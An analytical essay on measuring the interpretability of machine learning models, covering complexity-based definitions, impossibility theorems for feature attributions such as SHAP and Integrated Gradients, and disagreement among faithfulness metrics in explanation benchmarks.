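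A more basic problem with Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of interpretability, which Rao acknowledges, is that no program can compute it for every function. If a 10,000-bit program could, a few extra lines would let it search through finite tables until it found one with a complexity above a million bits, then reproduce that table. The table would then have a program of little more than 10,000 bits, which contradicts its complexity being above a million. Any program we find for a function sets an upper limit on its complexity, but in general we can't prove that no shorter one exists.

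Rao therefore suggests approximations for common types of model. The complexity of a linear model with *n* features is at most of the order of *n* log *n*, and that of a tree with *T* nodes is at most of the order of *T* log *T*. "Of the order of" leaves out a constant multiplier, so we cannot use these approximations to tell whether the apartment formula is simpler than a tree with three nodes. The approximations can also be far too high because they again depend only on size. For example, a tree with a thousand nodes that predicts the same price at the end of every path computes a constant, but its approximation is still based on all thousand nodes.

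The value of *K*(*g*) also depends on the choice of universal machine. A theorem guarantees that the values on any two machines differ by at most a constant *c*, which is the same for every function. This constant is roughly the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. It limits the difference between the values, not their ratio as Rao's phrase "constant factor" implies, so it matters most for small models. For example, if *c* is 2,000 bits, and one machine has a built-in command for linear formulas while the other has one for trees, the apartment formula might take 100 bits on the first machine and 600 on the second, while a small tree might take 600 on the first and 100 on the second. Both differences are well within the limit, but the machines rank the models in opposite orders. A difference of 2,000 bits is negligible for a function that needs a billion bits, but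 the models people can read are small.

Even with an agreed machine, a function with a short program can be hard to understand, and one with a long program can be easy. Rao is therefore surely wrong to equate Kolmogorov complexity with the minimum mental effort needed to understand a function. The program for a standard cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles data, fits on a few pages, but its designers made sure nobody could guess the output without running it. A telephone directory contains little pattern to compress, so the shortest program that reproduces its numbers is long, yet anyone who knows the alphabet can use it.

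### Reaching the same answer by two routes

Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability by whether the user and the model agree. Let *m* be the model, *h* the user's own way of reasoning, and *τ* a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if

*τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*)) for every input *x*.

Barbiero and colleagues describe a property called inference equivariance, which can be drawn as a square. The model's input is at the top left and its output is at the top right. Below them are the same input and output in the user's terms. The model's computation runs along the top edge, the user's reasoning along the bottom, and a translation down each side. The property holds if both routes from the top left to the bottom right, computing then translating and translating then reasoning, always lead to the same answer. Mathematicians then say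 that the square commutes.

In their example, a model receives two numbers that describe a printed digit, which is either zero or one. In the translation, *X*₁ = 1 means "the digit is one", *X*₂ = 1 means "it is red", and an output of 1 means "even". For a zero that is not red, the model receives (0, 0) and returns 1, which translates to "even". A user who starts from the translated input, "not one and not red", concludes that the digit is zero and also answers "even".

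| Digit | Model's input (*X*₁, *X*₂) | Model's output, translated | User's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, not red | (0, 0) | Even | Even |
| Zero, red | (0, 1) | Even | Even |
| One, not red | (1, 0) | Odd | Odd |
| One, red | (1, 1) | Not listed | Odd |

Barbiero and colleagues list only the first three cases, and the square commutes for all of them. But a model that returned "odd" only for ones that are not red would also match these cases, and it would wrongly call a red one "even". To guarantee agreement by testing, the user has to check every row.

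Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of rows, so *D* features require 2^*D* rows. Ten features require 1,024 rows, and the 100 pixels of a 10-by-10 black-and-white image require about 1.3 × 10³⁰, too many for anyone to check.

However, the exponential growth in work applies to checking cases one by one. A user who can read the apartment formula and reason with it will agree with the model about every possible apartment, and a line of algebra proves this without a table. This growth becomes a problem when the user can't see the formula or when the formula is too complicated for such a proof.

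Barbiero and colleagues propose to shrink the table by describing inputs with a few concepts, which must keep all the information in the pixels that matters for the output. If ten yes-or-no concepts are enough for the 100-pixel images, the table shrinks from 10³⁰ rows to 1,024, and each row covers every image with the same concepts. The translation must also preserve meaning. Barbiero and colleagues treat a concept as a word paired with the set of objects it applies to. For example, "red" can be translated as the Latin "rubrum", which applies to the same objects, but not as "unum", which means "one".

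Using concepts makes it much easier to check how a model gets from those concepts to an output. But the model also has to get from pixels to concepts, often through a neural network, and much of the difficulty moves to this earlier step. To guarantee that the model detects "red" in exactly the right images, someone would again have to check all 10³⁰ of them or find a proof.

The definition has advantages over a size count. It applies to any type of model, and it recognises that a model may be interpretable to one person and opaque to another. A model can also be partially interpretable, if the square commutes for only some inputs. To turn this into a score, however, someone must decide how much each input counts. If a loan officer can predict the model's decisions on ordinary applications but not on rare ones, the score will fall as the rare ones get more weight. Someone must also specify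 the user and the translation. Barbiero and colleagues themselves call the definition "not universal".

In the later paper, Barbiero and colleagues claim mathematical universality and no longer treat correct prediction as sufficient. The model must also have a structure that the user can reason about. Their example is a model that responds when exactly one of two inputs is on. In a simplified version, its internal score is 1 if one input is on and 0 if both or neither are. A student who can only add separate contributions would give each input a value of 1 and expect a score of 2 when both are on. A researcher who can also subtract 2 when both are on gets all four cases right, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

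### Objective scores from chosen premises

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, a 2026 paper led by Barbiero, turns this approach into a procedure for producing metrics. The procedure starts with premises about what a user needs, expresses them as symmetries, and converts each symmetry into a constraint. A symmetry here is a change that leaves something important the same, as turning a circle leaves its shape the same. The size of any violation measures how far the model falls short.

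The paper works this out for users with a fixed vocabulary and limited time or computing power. Its first premise is that each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user. If the user considers one apartment more spacious than another, the model must also give it a higher score for "spacious". The corresponding constraint penalises pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues tested three vision-language models on copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red. The models often ranked the copies incorrectly, and two of them could change their answer when the same pair appeared in the opposite order.

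The second premise is that the output must depend only on the shared concepts. If those concepts are floor area and bathrooms, a change in the wallpaper must not affect the price. For a model with one output, the violation is the share of the output's sensitivity that lies outside the concepts, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The paper applies this measure to the written reasoning that the language model Qwen2.5 produced alongside its answers, and finds violations above 0.8. In Steerling-8B, a language model built around labelled concepts, the violation fell below 0.1 with about 500 of its 33,000 concepts. Even 500 would be too many for most people to inspect.

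The third premise is that the model must combine the concepts in a way that the user can follow. For a user who can handle only straight-line relationships, the corresponding symmetry is

*f*(*c*) = ½ [*f*(*c* + *δ*) + *f*(*c* − *δ*)].

Under this condition, the output for any concept value *c* equals the average of the outputs at equal distances *δ* on either side. The apartment formula meets it. For example, the price at 1,000 square feet is halfway between the prices at 900 and 1,100. A formula that used the square of the floor area would fail, because the average of the two outer prices would be higher than the middle price.

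*The Standard Interpretable Model* holds that once the premises are fixed, these constraints objectively determine how interpretable a model is, and that researchers can check them without a user study. This is convincing about whether a model satisfies a constraint, but less so about the size of a violation. Suppose an output rises by 3 for each unit of a shared concept and by 4 for each unit of a feature outside the vocabulary. The violation of the second constraint is 4² / (3² + 4²), or 0.64. If we measure the outside feature in units one-tenth as large, the output rises by only 0.4 per unit, and the violation falls to about 0.02, although the model and the user are the same. Comparing two imperfect models therefore requires agreed units as well as agreed premises. It also requires weights for the constraints if one model does better on one constraint and worse on another.

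The paper acknowledges that the premises vary with the user, the task and the domain. It compares changing them to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different but consistent geometry. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees on a flat surface and to more on a sphere. Both results are objective, but no single sum holds for all triangles unless the surface is specified.

The same is true of rankings of models. A tree might predict $800,000 for apartments below 1,000 square feet and $1,500,000 for larger ones. For a user who reasons in straight lines, the apartment formula satisfies the third constraint and this tree violates it at the jump. For a user who reasons in fixed price bands with a boundary at 1,000 square feet, the tree satisfies the constraint, while the formula violates it because its price keeps rising within each band. We could not determine which model is more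 interpretable to people in general by analyzing the two models further.

This answers Murphy's objection to a universal definition, but it doesn't provide a universal measure, because the same procedure can rank models differently for users with different premises. One model is more interpretable for everyone only if it does at least as well under every user's premises and better under some.

It also leaves much of the work to whoever describes the user. The third premise can accommodate any set of functions that a person can follow, but the theory doesn't specify which set is right for loan officers. *The Standard Interpretable Model* recommends user studies to answer such questions. If a study found that loan officers can follow a sum of five factors but not a product of two, a computer could check thousands of models against that finding without consulting the officers again.

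## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

If loan officers can follow a sum of at most five factors and the bank's model is more complicated than that, any explanation they can follow must leave something out. Since 2022, several papers have proved limits on such explanations, under names like "no free lunch theorem" and "impossibility theorem". Most of the proofs are short, and they rule out less than the names suggest.

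### One line, two neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular explanation methods all approximate the black box *f* with a linear model *g* and use the coefficients of *g* as feature attributions. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, meaning the inputs over which *g* should match *f*, and in how they measure the mismatch.

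Vanilla Gradients uses a vanishingly small neighbourhood, so its attributions are the slopes of *f* at the input. SmoothGrad averages the slopes at random points around the input. Integrated Gradients averages them along a straight line from a baseline, usually zero, to the input, and multiplies each average by the change in that feature. LIME and KernelSHAP switch off random combinations of features and fit a linear model to the results, but weight the combinations differently. KernelSHAP's weights make it an estimate of SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features.

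For *f*(*x*) = *x*² and an input of 3, Vanilla Gradients gives 6, the slope at that point. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 takes the average slope between 0 and 3, which is 3, and multiplies it by the input to get 9, the total change in the output. Both numbers are correct. The 6 is useful to someone who wants to know the effect of a small change in *x*, and the 9 to someone comparing the input with the baseline. Han and colleagues think such differences explain why methods so often disagree about the same prediction.

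Their no-free-lunch theorem takes its name from learning theory. There, as *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) puts it, every learner has tasks on which it fails while other learners succeed. The version for explanations starts with the distance between the model *f* and the class *G* of permitted explanations:

*d*(*f*, *G*) = min over *g* in *G* of the largest error of *g* at any input.

In other words, *d* is the worst error of the best explanation. The theorem applies to any explanation *g*\* of the prediction at some input, however accurate it is nearby. It states that the same input has another neighbourhood in which the largest error of *g*\* is at least *d*(*f*, *G*).

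To prove it, let the new neighbourhood be the straight line from the original input to the point in the whole domain where *g*\* is most wrong. The largest error of *g*\* on this line is then its largest error anywhere, which is at least *d*(*f*, *G*), as it is for every explanation in *G*.

Suppose we explain *f*(*x*) = *x*² on the range from 0 to 3 with straight lines. The tangent at *x* = 0 is the line *g*(*x*) = 0, which is off by at most 0.01 between 0 and 0.1 but by 9 at *x* = 3. The best single line for the whole range is 3*x* − 1.125. It is too low by 1.125 at both ends and too high by 1.125 in the middle, so *d*(*f*, *G*) is 1.125.

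| Explanation | Largest error from 0 to 0.1 | Largest error from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| *g*(*x*) = 0 | 0.01 | 9 |
| *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

The ranking of the two lines reverses when the range changes. This reversal is a bigger problem for a universal measure than the theorem, which guarantees only that each line does badly somewhere. The theorem doesn't guarantee that another line would do better there, and no line can beat 1.125 over the whole range.

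The theorem rules nothing out when the permitted explanations include the model itself, because the distance is then zero and every error is at least zero. For example, the apartment formula is linear, so a linear explanation can match it everywhere. If we allow quadratic explanations, *x*² can explain itself too. The theorem also applies to a single explanation, not to a method that can produce a new one for each neighbourhood. Han and colleagues accept this. They hold that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies a neighbourhood, and that the best explanation is then the one with the smallest error there.

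Han and colleagues illustrated the point with a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy. For 100 test cases, each method picked out the least important features. The researchers then altered those features and measured how far the prediction moved, with smaller movements counting as better. Which methods did best depended on how they altered the features. LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and two similar methods did best when they replaced the features with zero, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when they added random noise.

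As a sanity check, Han and colleagues also propose that an explanation of a linear black box should recover its coefficients. On continuous data, Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad pass. For the floor area of the smaller apartment, both would give $1,000 per square foot, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would give $750,000, the coefficient times 750 square feet. Han and colleagues count the second answer as a failure, but a seller who wants to know how much of the price comes from floor area would find it more useful, so even this check favours one question over another.

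### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that attributions from complete and linear methods, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can be uninformative about the model's behaviour right next to the input. This matters even to a user who cares only about small changes to the input, whom an explanation that fails far from it may not worry.

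Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, or its average output over the baselines if there are several. For the larger apartment in the earlier example, the attributions of $700,000 for bathrooms and $1,300,000 for floor area add up to $2,000,000. This is the difference between its price of $1,740,000 and the −$260,000 that the formula gives for no bathrooms and no floor area. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of parts, its attributions are the sums of the attributions for the parts. If one part of a price depends only on bathrooms and another only on floor area, each feature's attribution comes from its own part.

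Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user must choose between two competing claims about the model after seeing only the attribution. For instance, a rejected applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the chance of a loan. The user can follow any rule, including one that involves tossing a coin. We judge the rule by its probability of a correct answer when the output rises and when it falls, in each case for the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "rises" 70% of the time would score 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1. Under the theorem's conditions, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can achieve a total above 1.

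A model with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

- *f*₁(*x*) = *x*
- *f*₂(*x*) = 3*x* up to *x* = 0.5, and 2 − *x* after it

Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each. Integrated Gradients gets this for *f*₂ by averaging a slope of 3 over half the distance and a slope of −1 over the other half. If *x* increases from 1 to 1.1, the output of *f*₁ rises to 1.1, but the output of *f*₂ falls to 0.9. The user sees the same attribution for both models, so they must answer "rises" with the same probability *p* for each. Their answer is right for *f*₁ with probability *p* and for *f*₂ with probability 1 − *p*, and these probabilities add up to 1.

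Completeness is enough for this example because there is only one attribution to assign. With more features, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so a method could still give *x* different attributions in the two models by changing those of other features to compensate. Linearity prevents this. If we add the same function of other features to *f*₁ and *f*₂, *x* still gets an attribution of 1 in both cases.

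The theorem assumes that models are flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the input, which neural networks easily are. It also assumes that the question is about behaviour in a limited region around the input, leaving room outside that region for the model's output to compensate. If the user knew the model was a straight line, an attribution of 1 would reveal its slope. If the question were how much the output changed between 0 and 1, the attribution would answer it exactly.

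Vanilla Gradients, which is not complete, works well for the first question, giving 1 for *f*₁ and −1 for *f*₂. But at an input of 1, it gives 2 for both *x*² and 2*x*, although *x*² has risen by 1 from the baseline and 2*x* has risen by 2. Integrated Gradients distinguishes them. Each method is therefore better for one of the questions.

*Prospector Heads* (2024), a method for attributing the predictions of large models, was designed to work outside completeness and linearity because of the theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but this doesn't show that the method works, since the theorem also wouldn't apply to a program that gave each feature a random number.

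### Putting the question to the model

Bilodeau and colleagues also experimented with neural networks on real data and found that the theorem applies there too, so contrived functions are not the only ones that behave like *f*₂. On their poster about the work, they describe understanding a black box as "not well defined without a concrete downstream task", which is close to Dinu and colleagues' complaint about universal measures. But Bilodeau and colleagues also offer a remedy, concluding that users should define the task first.

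The remedy is to run the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for the task. We can find out what a small increase in *x* does by evaluating the model at 1 and 1.1. These two evaluations are enough to distinguish *f*₁ from *f*₂, which no complete attribution can do. A researcher could test whether an image classifier relies on a watermark by adding the watermark to a sample of images and counting how many classifications change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated evaluation of this kind can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

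Brute force can take many evaluations, which a bank can easily run on its own model but a rejected applicant cannot. SHAP can also require a lot of computation, since an exact calculation with 20 features involves more than a million combinations. With brute force, the user must also state the question precisely. Lowering *x* from 1 to 0.5 raises the output of *f*₂ to 1.5, while lowering it to 0 reduces the output to 0, so "What happens if *x* goes down?" has no single answer. Each new question also requires new evaluations. Reusing one attribution for every question would avoid this, but the theorem shows that the attribution may not contain the answer.

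### When the input, the data or the model changes

Researchers often want explanations to be robust, so that a small change in the input doesn't greatly change the attributions. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that this can conflict with recourse, meaning advice on how to get a different decision. Suppose that a model approves applicants who score below 2 or above 8 on some feature, and that each applicant can change the score by up to 4. An applicant at 3 can succeed only by going down, so the attribution should be negative. An applicant at 7 can succeed only by going up, so it should be positive. If the attribution changes gradually in between, it must be zero at some score, and an applicant with that score gets no direction despite having a way to succeed. One solution Fokkema and colleagues discuss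 is to allow several attributions at once, so that an applicant at 5 could learn that either direction would work.

A theorem from July 2026 concerns changes in the data. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, compares the true model with the simpler model that an explanation implies. On the original data, their average losses differ by at most *ε*₀. But there is a group of inputs on which the explanation's average loss is higher by at least *δ*. If we draw a share *λ* of the cases from this group and the rest from the original data, the explanation's average loss exceeds the true model's by at least

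*λδ* − *ε*₀.

Suppose the losses are wrong decisions, and the explanation makes at most one more per hundred cases on the original data but at least 50 more per hundred in the group. Then *ε*₀ is 0.01 and *δ* is 0.5. If a tenth of the cases come from the group, the gap rises to at least 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.04, or four extra wrong decisions per hundred.

Li concludes that no single explanation that simplifies the model can stay faithful under every distribution. The calculation is sound, but it assumes that the explanation has a group of errors. The complexity gap theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation is wrong on at least one input, possibly by a tiny amount. The result matters more in practice when the data are likely to shift towards the explanation's mistakes. Li recommends combining a set of explanations, and reports more accurate predictions of customer churn, clinical survival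 and clicks. But if the combined explanation is also simpler than the true model and has its own group of errors, Li's theorem applies to it too.

Retraining can change explanations as well. When two features are strongly correlated, as income and debt-to-income ratio often are in lending data, training can produce equally accurate models that rank them in opposite orders. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking can then match each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. The argument takes four lines: a fixed order for the two features must be wrong for one of the models. (Caraker and colleagues also describe Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist. They can, since SHAP has both.)

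Put this way, the result is hardly surprising, because if two models use income differently, faithful explanations of them should differ too. More informatively, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging SHAP values over 25 or more trained models and reporting a tie when two features are interchangeable. The average is stable, but it describes a family of models rather than the single model a bank uses to reject an applicant.

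The disagreement may also be mild. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a linear formula and computed SHAP values for five kinds of model trained on them. Credit inquiries ranked first and length of credit history second in all five, as in the formula. The order of the remaining two features, whose true importances were 25 and 24, was reversed in two models.

### Limits on methods are not limits on measures

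These theorems show that explanations of certain kinds must fail at something, but none of them is about scoring interpretability. A measure can still rank explanations that all have faults, just as an exam can rank students when nobody answers every question correctly. The theorems therefore can't establish that a universal measure is impossible.

For example, we could score each straight line by its largest error between 0 and 3. This score is well-defined, and it ranks 3*x* − 1.125 first. But the ranking would be the same for a user who needs to understand the model only between 0 and 0.1, where the line *g*(*x*) = 0 is more than a hundred times as accurate. Averaging the errors over many ranges wouldn't remove the problem, because someone would have to decide how much each range counts.

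In the earlier example of an auditor and a newcomer, we needed weights because faithfulness competed with simplicity. Here we need them within faithfulness itself, the component that Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend as well-defined and that seems not to depend on the user. Whether an attribution of 1 matches what *f*₂ computes depends on whether we ask about the change since the baseline or about the next small step. Faithfulness can be objective once we choose the question, but the theorems give no reason to expect one method to be best for every question.

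### How much do worst cases matter?

Most of these proofs construct a model or a neighbourhood on which an explanation fails, but such cases may be rare. Molnar, in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, recalls getting a shock from a toaster and still considers toasters useful on balance. In Molnar's experience, different explanation methods usually give a coherent picture of a model, and SHAP values reproduce the slopes of linear models and the curves of additive ones. Molnar concedes, however, that showing whether explanations do more good than harm overall would hardly be feasible, because it would require a representative sample of their real uses and a way to measure success.

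*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) argues that the average fidelity of explanations can be useful, just as average accuracy remains a central measure of predictive models although it hides errors on particular inputs. But an average is always over some distribution of inputs or models. Bilodeau and colleagues' average-case result, for example, depends on which models the user is likely to meet. If a coin toss decides between *f*₁ and *f*₂, the user's guess about the next step will be wrong half the time on average. If nearly all models in use resemble *f*₁, a user who always answers "rises" will nearly always be right. That success comes from what the user already knew about the models, since the attribution is 1 either way.

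Averages are also less reassuring when the person supplying the explanation has an interest in the result, because that person may deliberately choose a bad case. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it*, describes a talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg distinguished cooperative from adversarial uses of explanations. A lender, for example, may prefer not to reveal why it refused a loan. Because the available methods explain the same decision differently, the lender can pick an explanation that is faithful by some definition and still hides the reason.

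Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a negative result that doesn't depend on a rare model. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the models the user considers possible to a set that is less able to fit random labels. By this standard, an explanation that repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative. Gradients are uninformative to a user who knows only that the model is differentiable. This holds even if the model is a straight line, because the user can't rule out a sharp bend just beyond the input. SHAP is also uninformative to a user who knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth.

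Their standard is severe because it takes no account of how probable the remaining models are. Someone with good reason to think sharp bends are unlikely can still learn something from a gradient. But the results also show that the reply about narrower tasks depends on the user knowing that the model meets certain conditions. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if the slopes are bounded and can't change too quickly, and that SHAP becomes informative if the trees have limited depth.

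Hullman worries that guarantees of this kind cover the simple models that least need explaining. This is true of many of the proofs, but a simple property can be useful even when the whole model is hard to understand. If a lender certifies that a higher income never lowers an applicant's chance of approval, the applicant knows without any attribution that raising their income won't hurt, though they may still want one to learn how much income matters. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties along with their explanations, or report how far from the input an explanation holds. In the example with *f*₁ and *f*₂, a guarantee that the slope stays between −1 and 1 would let an attribution of 1 rule out *f*₂, because the output could then rise by 1 between 0 and 1 only by rising steadily all the way.

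## Do existing explanation metrics agree with one another?

Developers rarely supply guarantees about a model's slope, so researchers usually compare explanations by scoring them with proxy metrics for faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that these metrics can rank the same pair of explanations differently, so the choice of metric partly determines which explanation is judged better.

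### How two metrics pick different winners

Suppose a classifier is fully confident that a photograph shows a cat. Covering the ears with a black patch lowers its confidence by 0.5, covering the eyes lowers it by 0.4 and covering the tail by 0.1, and these effects add up. Two saliency maps give the parts these attributions:

| Part | Drop in confidence | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
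| Eyes | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Tail | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The deletion metric removes the parts from highest to lowest attribution and records the confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, the confidence should fall quickly. With map A, the metric removes the ears first, and the confidence falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0. With map B, it removes the eyes first, and the confidence falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0. The score is the area under this curve, with the width scaled to 1, which is 0.37 for A and 0.40 for B. Lower is better, so A ranks first.

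Faithfulness correlation removes random, equal-sized sets of parts. The score is the correlation, across sets, between a set's total attribution and the drop in confidence when it is removed. If we remove one part at a time, B scores higher, at 0.88 to A's 0.78.

Deletion depends only on the order of the attributions, and A has the right order. Correlation also depends on their size. B swaps the order of the ears and eyes but is never off by more than 0.1, while A gives the eyes 0.15 instead of 0.4. A is the better map for finding which part matters most, and B for finding how much depends on the eyes. Some methods provide only an order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents one such method and tests it only with metrics that check order, since correlation would penalise it for sizes it isn't designed to estimate.

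The winner can also change while the metric stays the same. Suppose we blur the parts instead of blacking them out. The outline of the ears survives, so blurring them lowers the model's output by only 0.3, while blurring the eyes lowers it by 0.6. The deletion score is now 0.43 for A and 0.33 for B, so B wins. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that rankings by deletion and by the reverse metric, insertion, are highly sensitive to this choice of baseline. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the parts in order of attribution.

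### The LATEC benchmark

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, measured how often metrics conflict. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics on images, volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. Each kind of data had three datasets and three neural networks, which gave 7,560 combinations. Klein and colleagues scored 50 saliency maps for each combination, producing 378,000 scores. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six robustness, and three complexity, meaning how concise a map is.

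Occlusion covers one region of an image at a time and records how far the output falls. On images, it ranked second of the 17 methods by faithfulness correlation and fifteenth by deletion.

Klein and colleagues tested whether metrics agreed more than chance would predict. They calculated the variance of the ranks that all metrics for one criterion gave to one method, and used Levene's test to check whether it was significantly smaller than the variance of random ranks. On images, the metrics agreed by this test in a large majority of cases for three methods related to SHAP, including KernelSHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for four other methods, including Occlusion.

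The test used at most eleven ranks, so it could easily have missed moderate agreement in the other 73% of cases. Random ranks would also pass about 10% of the time, because Klein and colleagues set the significance level at 0.1. But the 27% is an average over three criteria, including complexity, whose metrics almost always agreed. Complexity has three of the 20 metrics and therefore a weight of 15%, so it could account for up to 15 of the 27 percentage points. The faithfulness metrics never passed the test for Occlusion.

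Agreement was also weak on point clouds. For PointNet, one of the networks, each method's faithfulness ranks had an average standard deviation of 2.9, compared with about 3.2 if the eleven methods were ranked at random.

Klein and colleagues found that the amount of disagreement hardly depended on the dataset or the network. It depended more on the explanation method, especially on how closely the method resembled the metric. Occlusion, for example, covered windows of 50 by 50 pixels, so it could not show which pixels within a window mattered and did badly on metrics that remove a few pixels at a time. But it ranked third on region perturbation, which removes whole patches much as Occlusion does.

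Across all methods, deletion and faithfulness correlation tended to agree, so Occlusion is an extreme case. Deletion's conflict with ROAD, a metric designed to correct a fault in deletion, is more troubling. An image full of black pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's confidence may fall because the image looks strange rather than because it has lost important information. ROAD instead fills the gaps with noisy estimates based on neighbouring pixels, and its rankings correlated negatively with those of deletion. If ROAD works as intended, deletion may partly reward methods for making images look strange. But Klein and colleagues found that ROAD's noise needs careful tuning, so we can't tell from their benchmark which metric is right.

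### Ranking by many metrics at once

Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting how much they disagree. For each metric, they take each method's median score on every pairing of dataset and network, average these medians, and rank the methods. They then report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks across the metrics. The standard deviation matters because a middling average can hide disagreement between metrics. On images, one method based on attention (the weights that some networks give to different parts of their input) had a median rank of 6, although it came first by three faithfulness metrics and sixteenth or last by three others.

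Averaging ranks is clearly better than choosing one metric or averaging raw scores, which have different units. But the average rank still depends on which metrics are included. Adding three near-copies of the deletion metric would lower Occlusion's ranking without any new evidence against it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) proposes a leaderboard that ranks systems on several dimensions without averaging their scores.

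Averaging across types of data can also mislead. Klein and colleagues report that Expected Gradients, which applies Integrated Gradients with many baselines instead of one, was consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness. Their rankings support this for images and volumes, but on point clouds its average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, and seven methods did better.

### Agreement is not validity

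The three complexity metrics in LATEC agreed with one another almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues did not believe the results. On images, all three ranked layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which tends to highlight a few separate pixels, as the least complex method. They ranked GradCAM, which highlights broad regions, much worse. Klein and colleagues thought the GradCAM maps looked more localised and less noisy.

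The metrics agreed because they had the same flaw of ignoring where the pixels are. One measures how unequally the attribution is distributed over the pixels, one measures its entropy, and one counts the pixels above a threshold. If we shuffled all the pixels in a map, a compact patch over a cat's ears would turn into scattered dots, but all three scores would stay exactly the same. Agreement from a fourth metric of this kind would therefore not strengthen the evidence.

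Metrics can also appear to agree because of how their ranks are calculated. In LATEC's results for volumes, faithfulness correlation and two other faithfulness metrics produced the same ranking of all 17 methods, although one of the two had correlated negatively with the others on images. The shared ranking also largely follows the order in which the results list the methods, with LIME third, KernelSHAP fourth and Vanilla Gradients fifth. Tied or missing scores would explain this pattern much better than real agreement among the three metrics.

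### Documents, tumours and chest X-rays

The benchmark *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, October 2026) found more agreement. It applied 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics to four models that process documents such as letters and receipts, using eight datasets. Five faithfulness metrics, including faithfulness correlation and a metric related to deletion, correlated strongly with one another. A sixth correlated moderately with them, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Three complexity metrics correlated with one another at about 0.54 to 0.66.

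Two other faithfulness metrics, Monotonicity and Infidelity, did not correlate with any other metric, and Saifullah and colleagues judged both unreliable. Monotonicity gives a score of 1 only if the output changes steadily in one direction as features are removed. Even slight noise breaks this pattern, so the score was nearly always 0. Infidelity gave almost the same score to every method except the two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues found this problem by testing whether the differences were statistically significant. A ranking alone would have hidden it, because even negligible differences produce a first and last place.

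Saifullah and colleagues found Occlusion to be the most faithful method, whereas its results in LATEC were mixed. The study's design explains at least part of this difference. Saifullah and colleagues grouped pixels into patches and parts of words into whole words before scoring, so Occlusion's coarseness lowered its scores less. They also gave the metrics the same groups and baselines as the explanation methods. Occlusion replaces groups of features with a baseline and measures how far the output falls, and most of the faithfulness metrics check the same thing. Using common groups is fairer than comparing pixels with patches, but it favours the method that most resembles the metrics.

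High-scoring methods also gave conflicting results about what a model relied on. Saifullah and colleagues applied the three best methods overall, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and raw attention, to a model that classifies scanned documents. Occlusion and raw attention indicated that the model relied mainly on the image of the page, while Integrated Gradients pointed to the text.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (October 2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues compared faithfulness with localization, meaning how well a saliency map matches a region that experts have marked. They trained a network to classify brain tumours in 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients, then trained a second version with an extra incentive to keep its saliency maps consistent when an image was flipped or cropped. The brightest point of the map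 fell inside the tumour in 36.02% of images for the second version, compared with 27.24% for the first. The share of total attribution inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%.

The three faithfulness metrics did not agree. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third metric, which removes whole regions, stayed at 0.57. The two changes are smaller than the typical variation between the groups of patients used for testing, so they may be noise. They may also have nothing to do with the heat maps. If a network stays more confident when parts of an image are missing, both the insertion and deletion scores rise regardless of the pixel order, and a higher score counts as better for insertion but worse for deletion.

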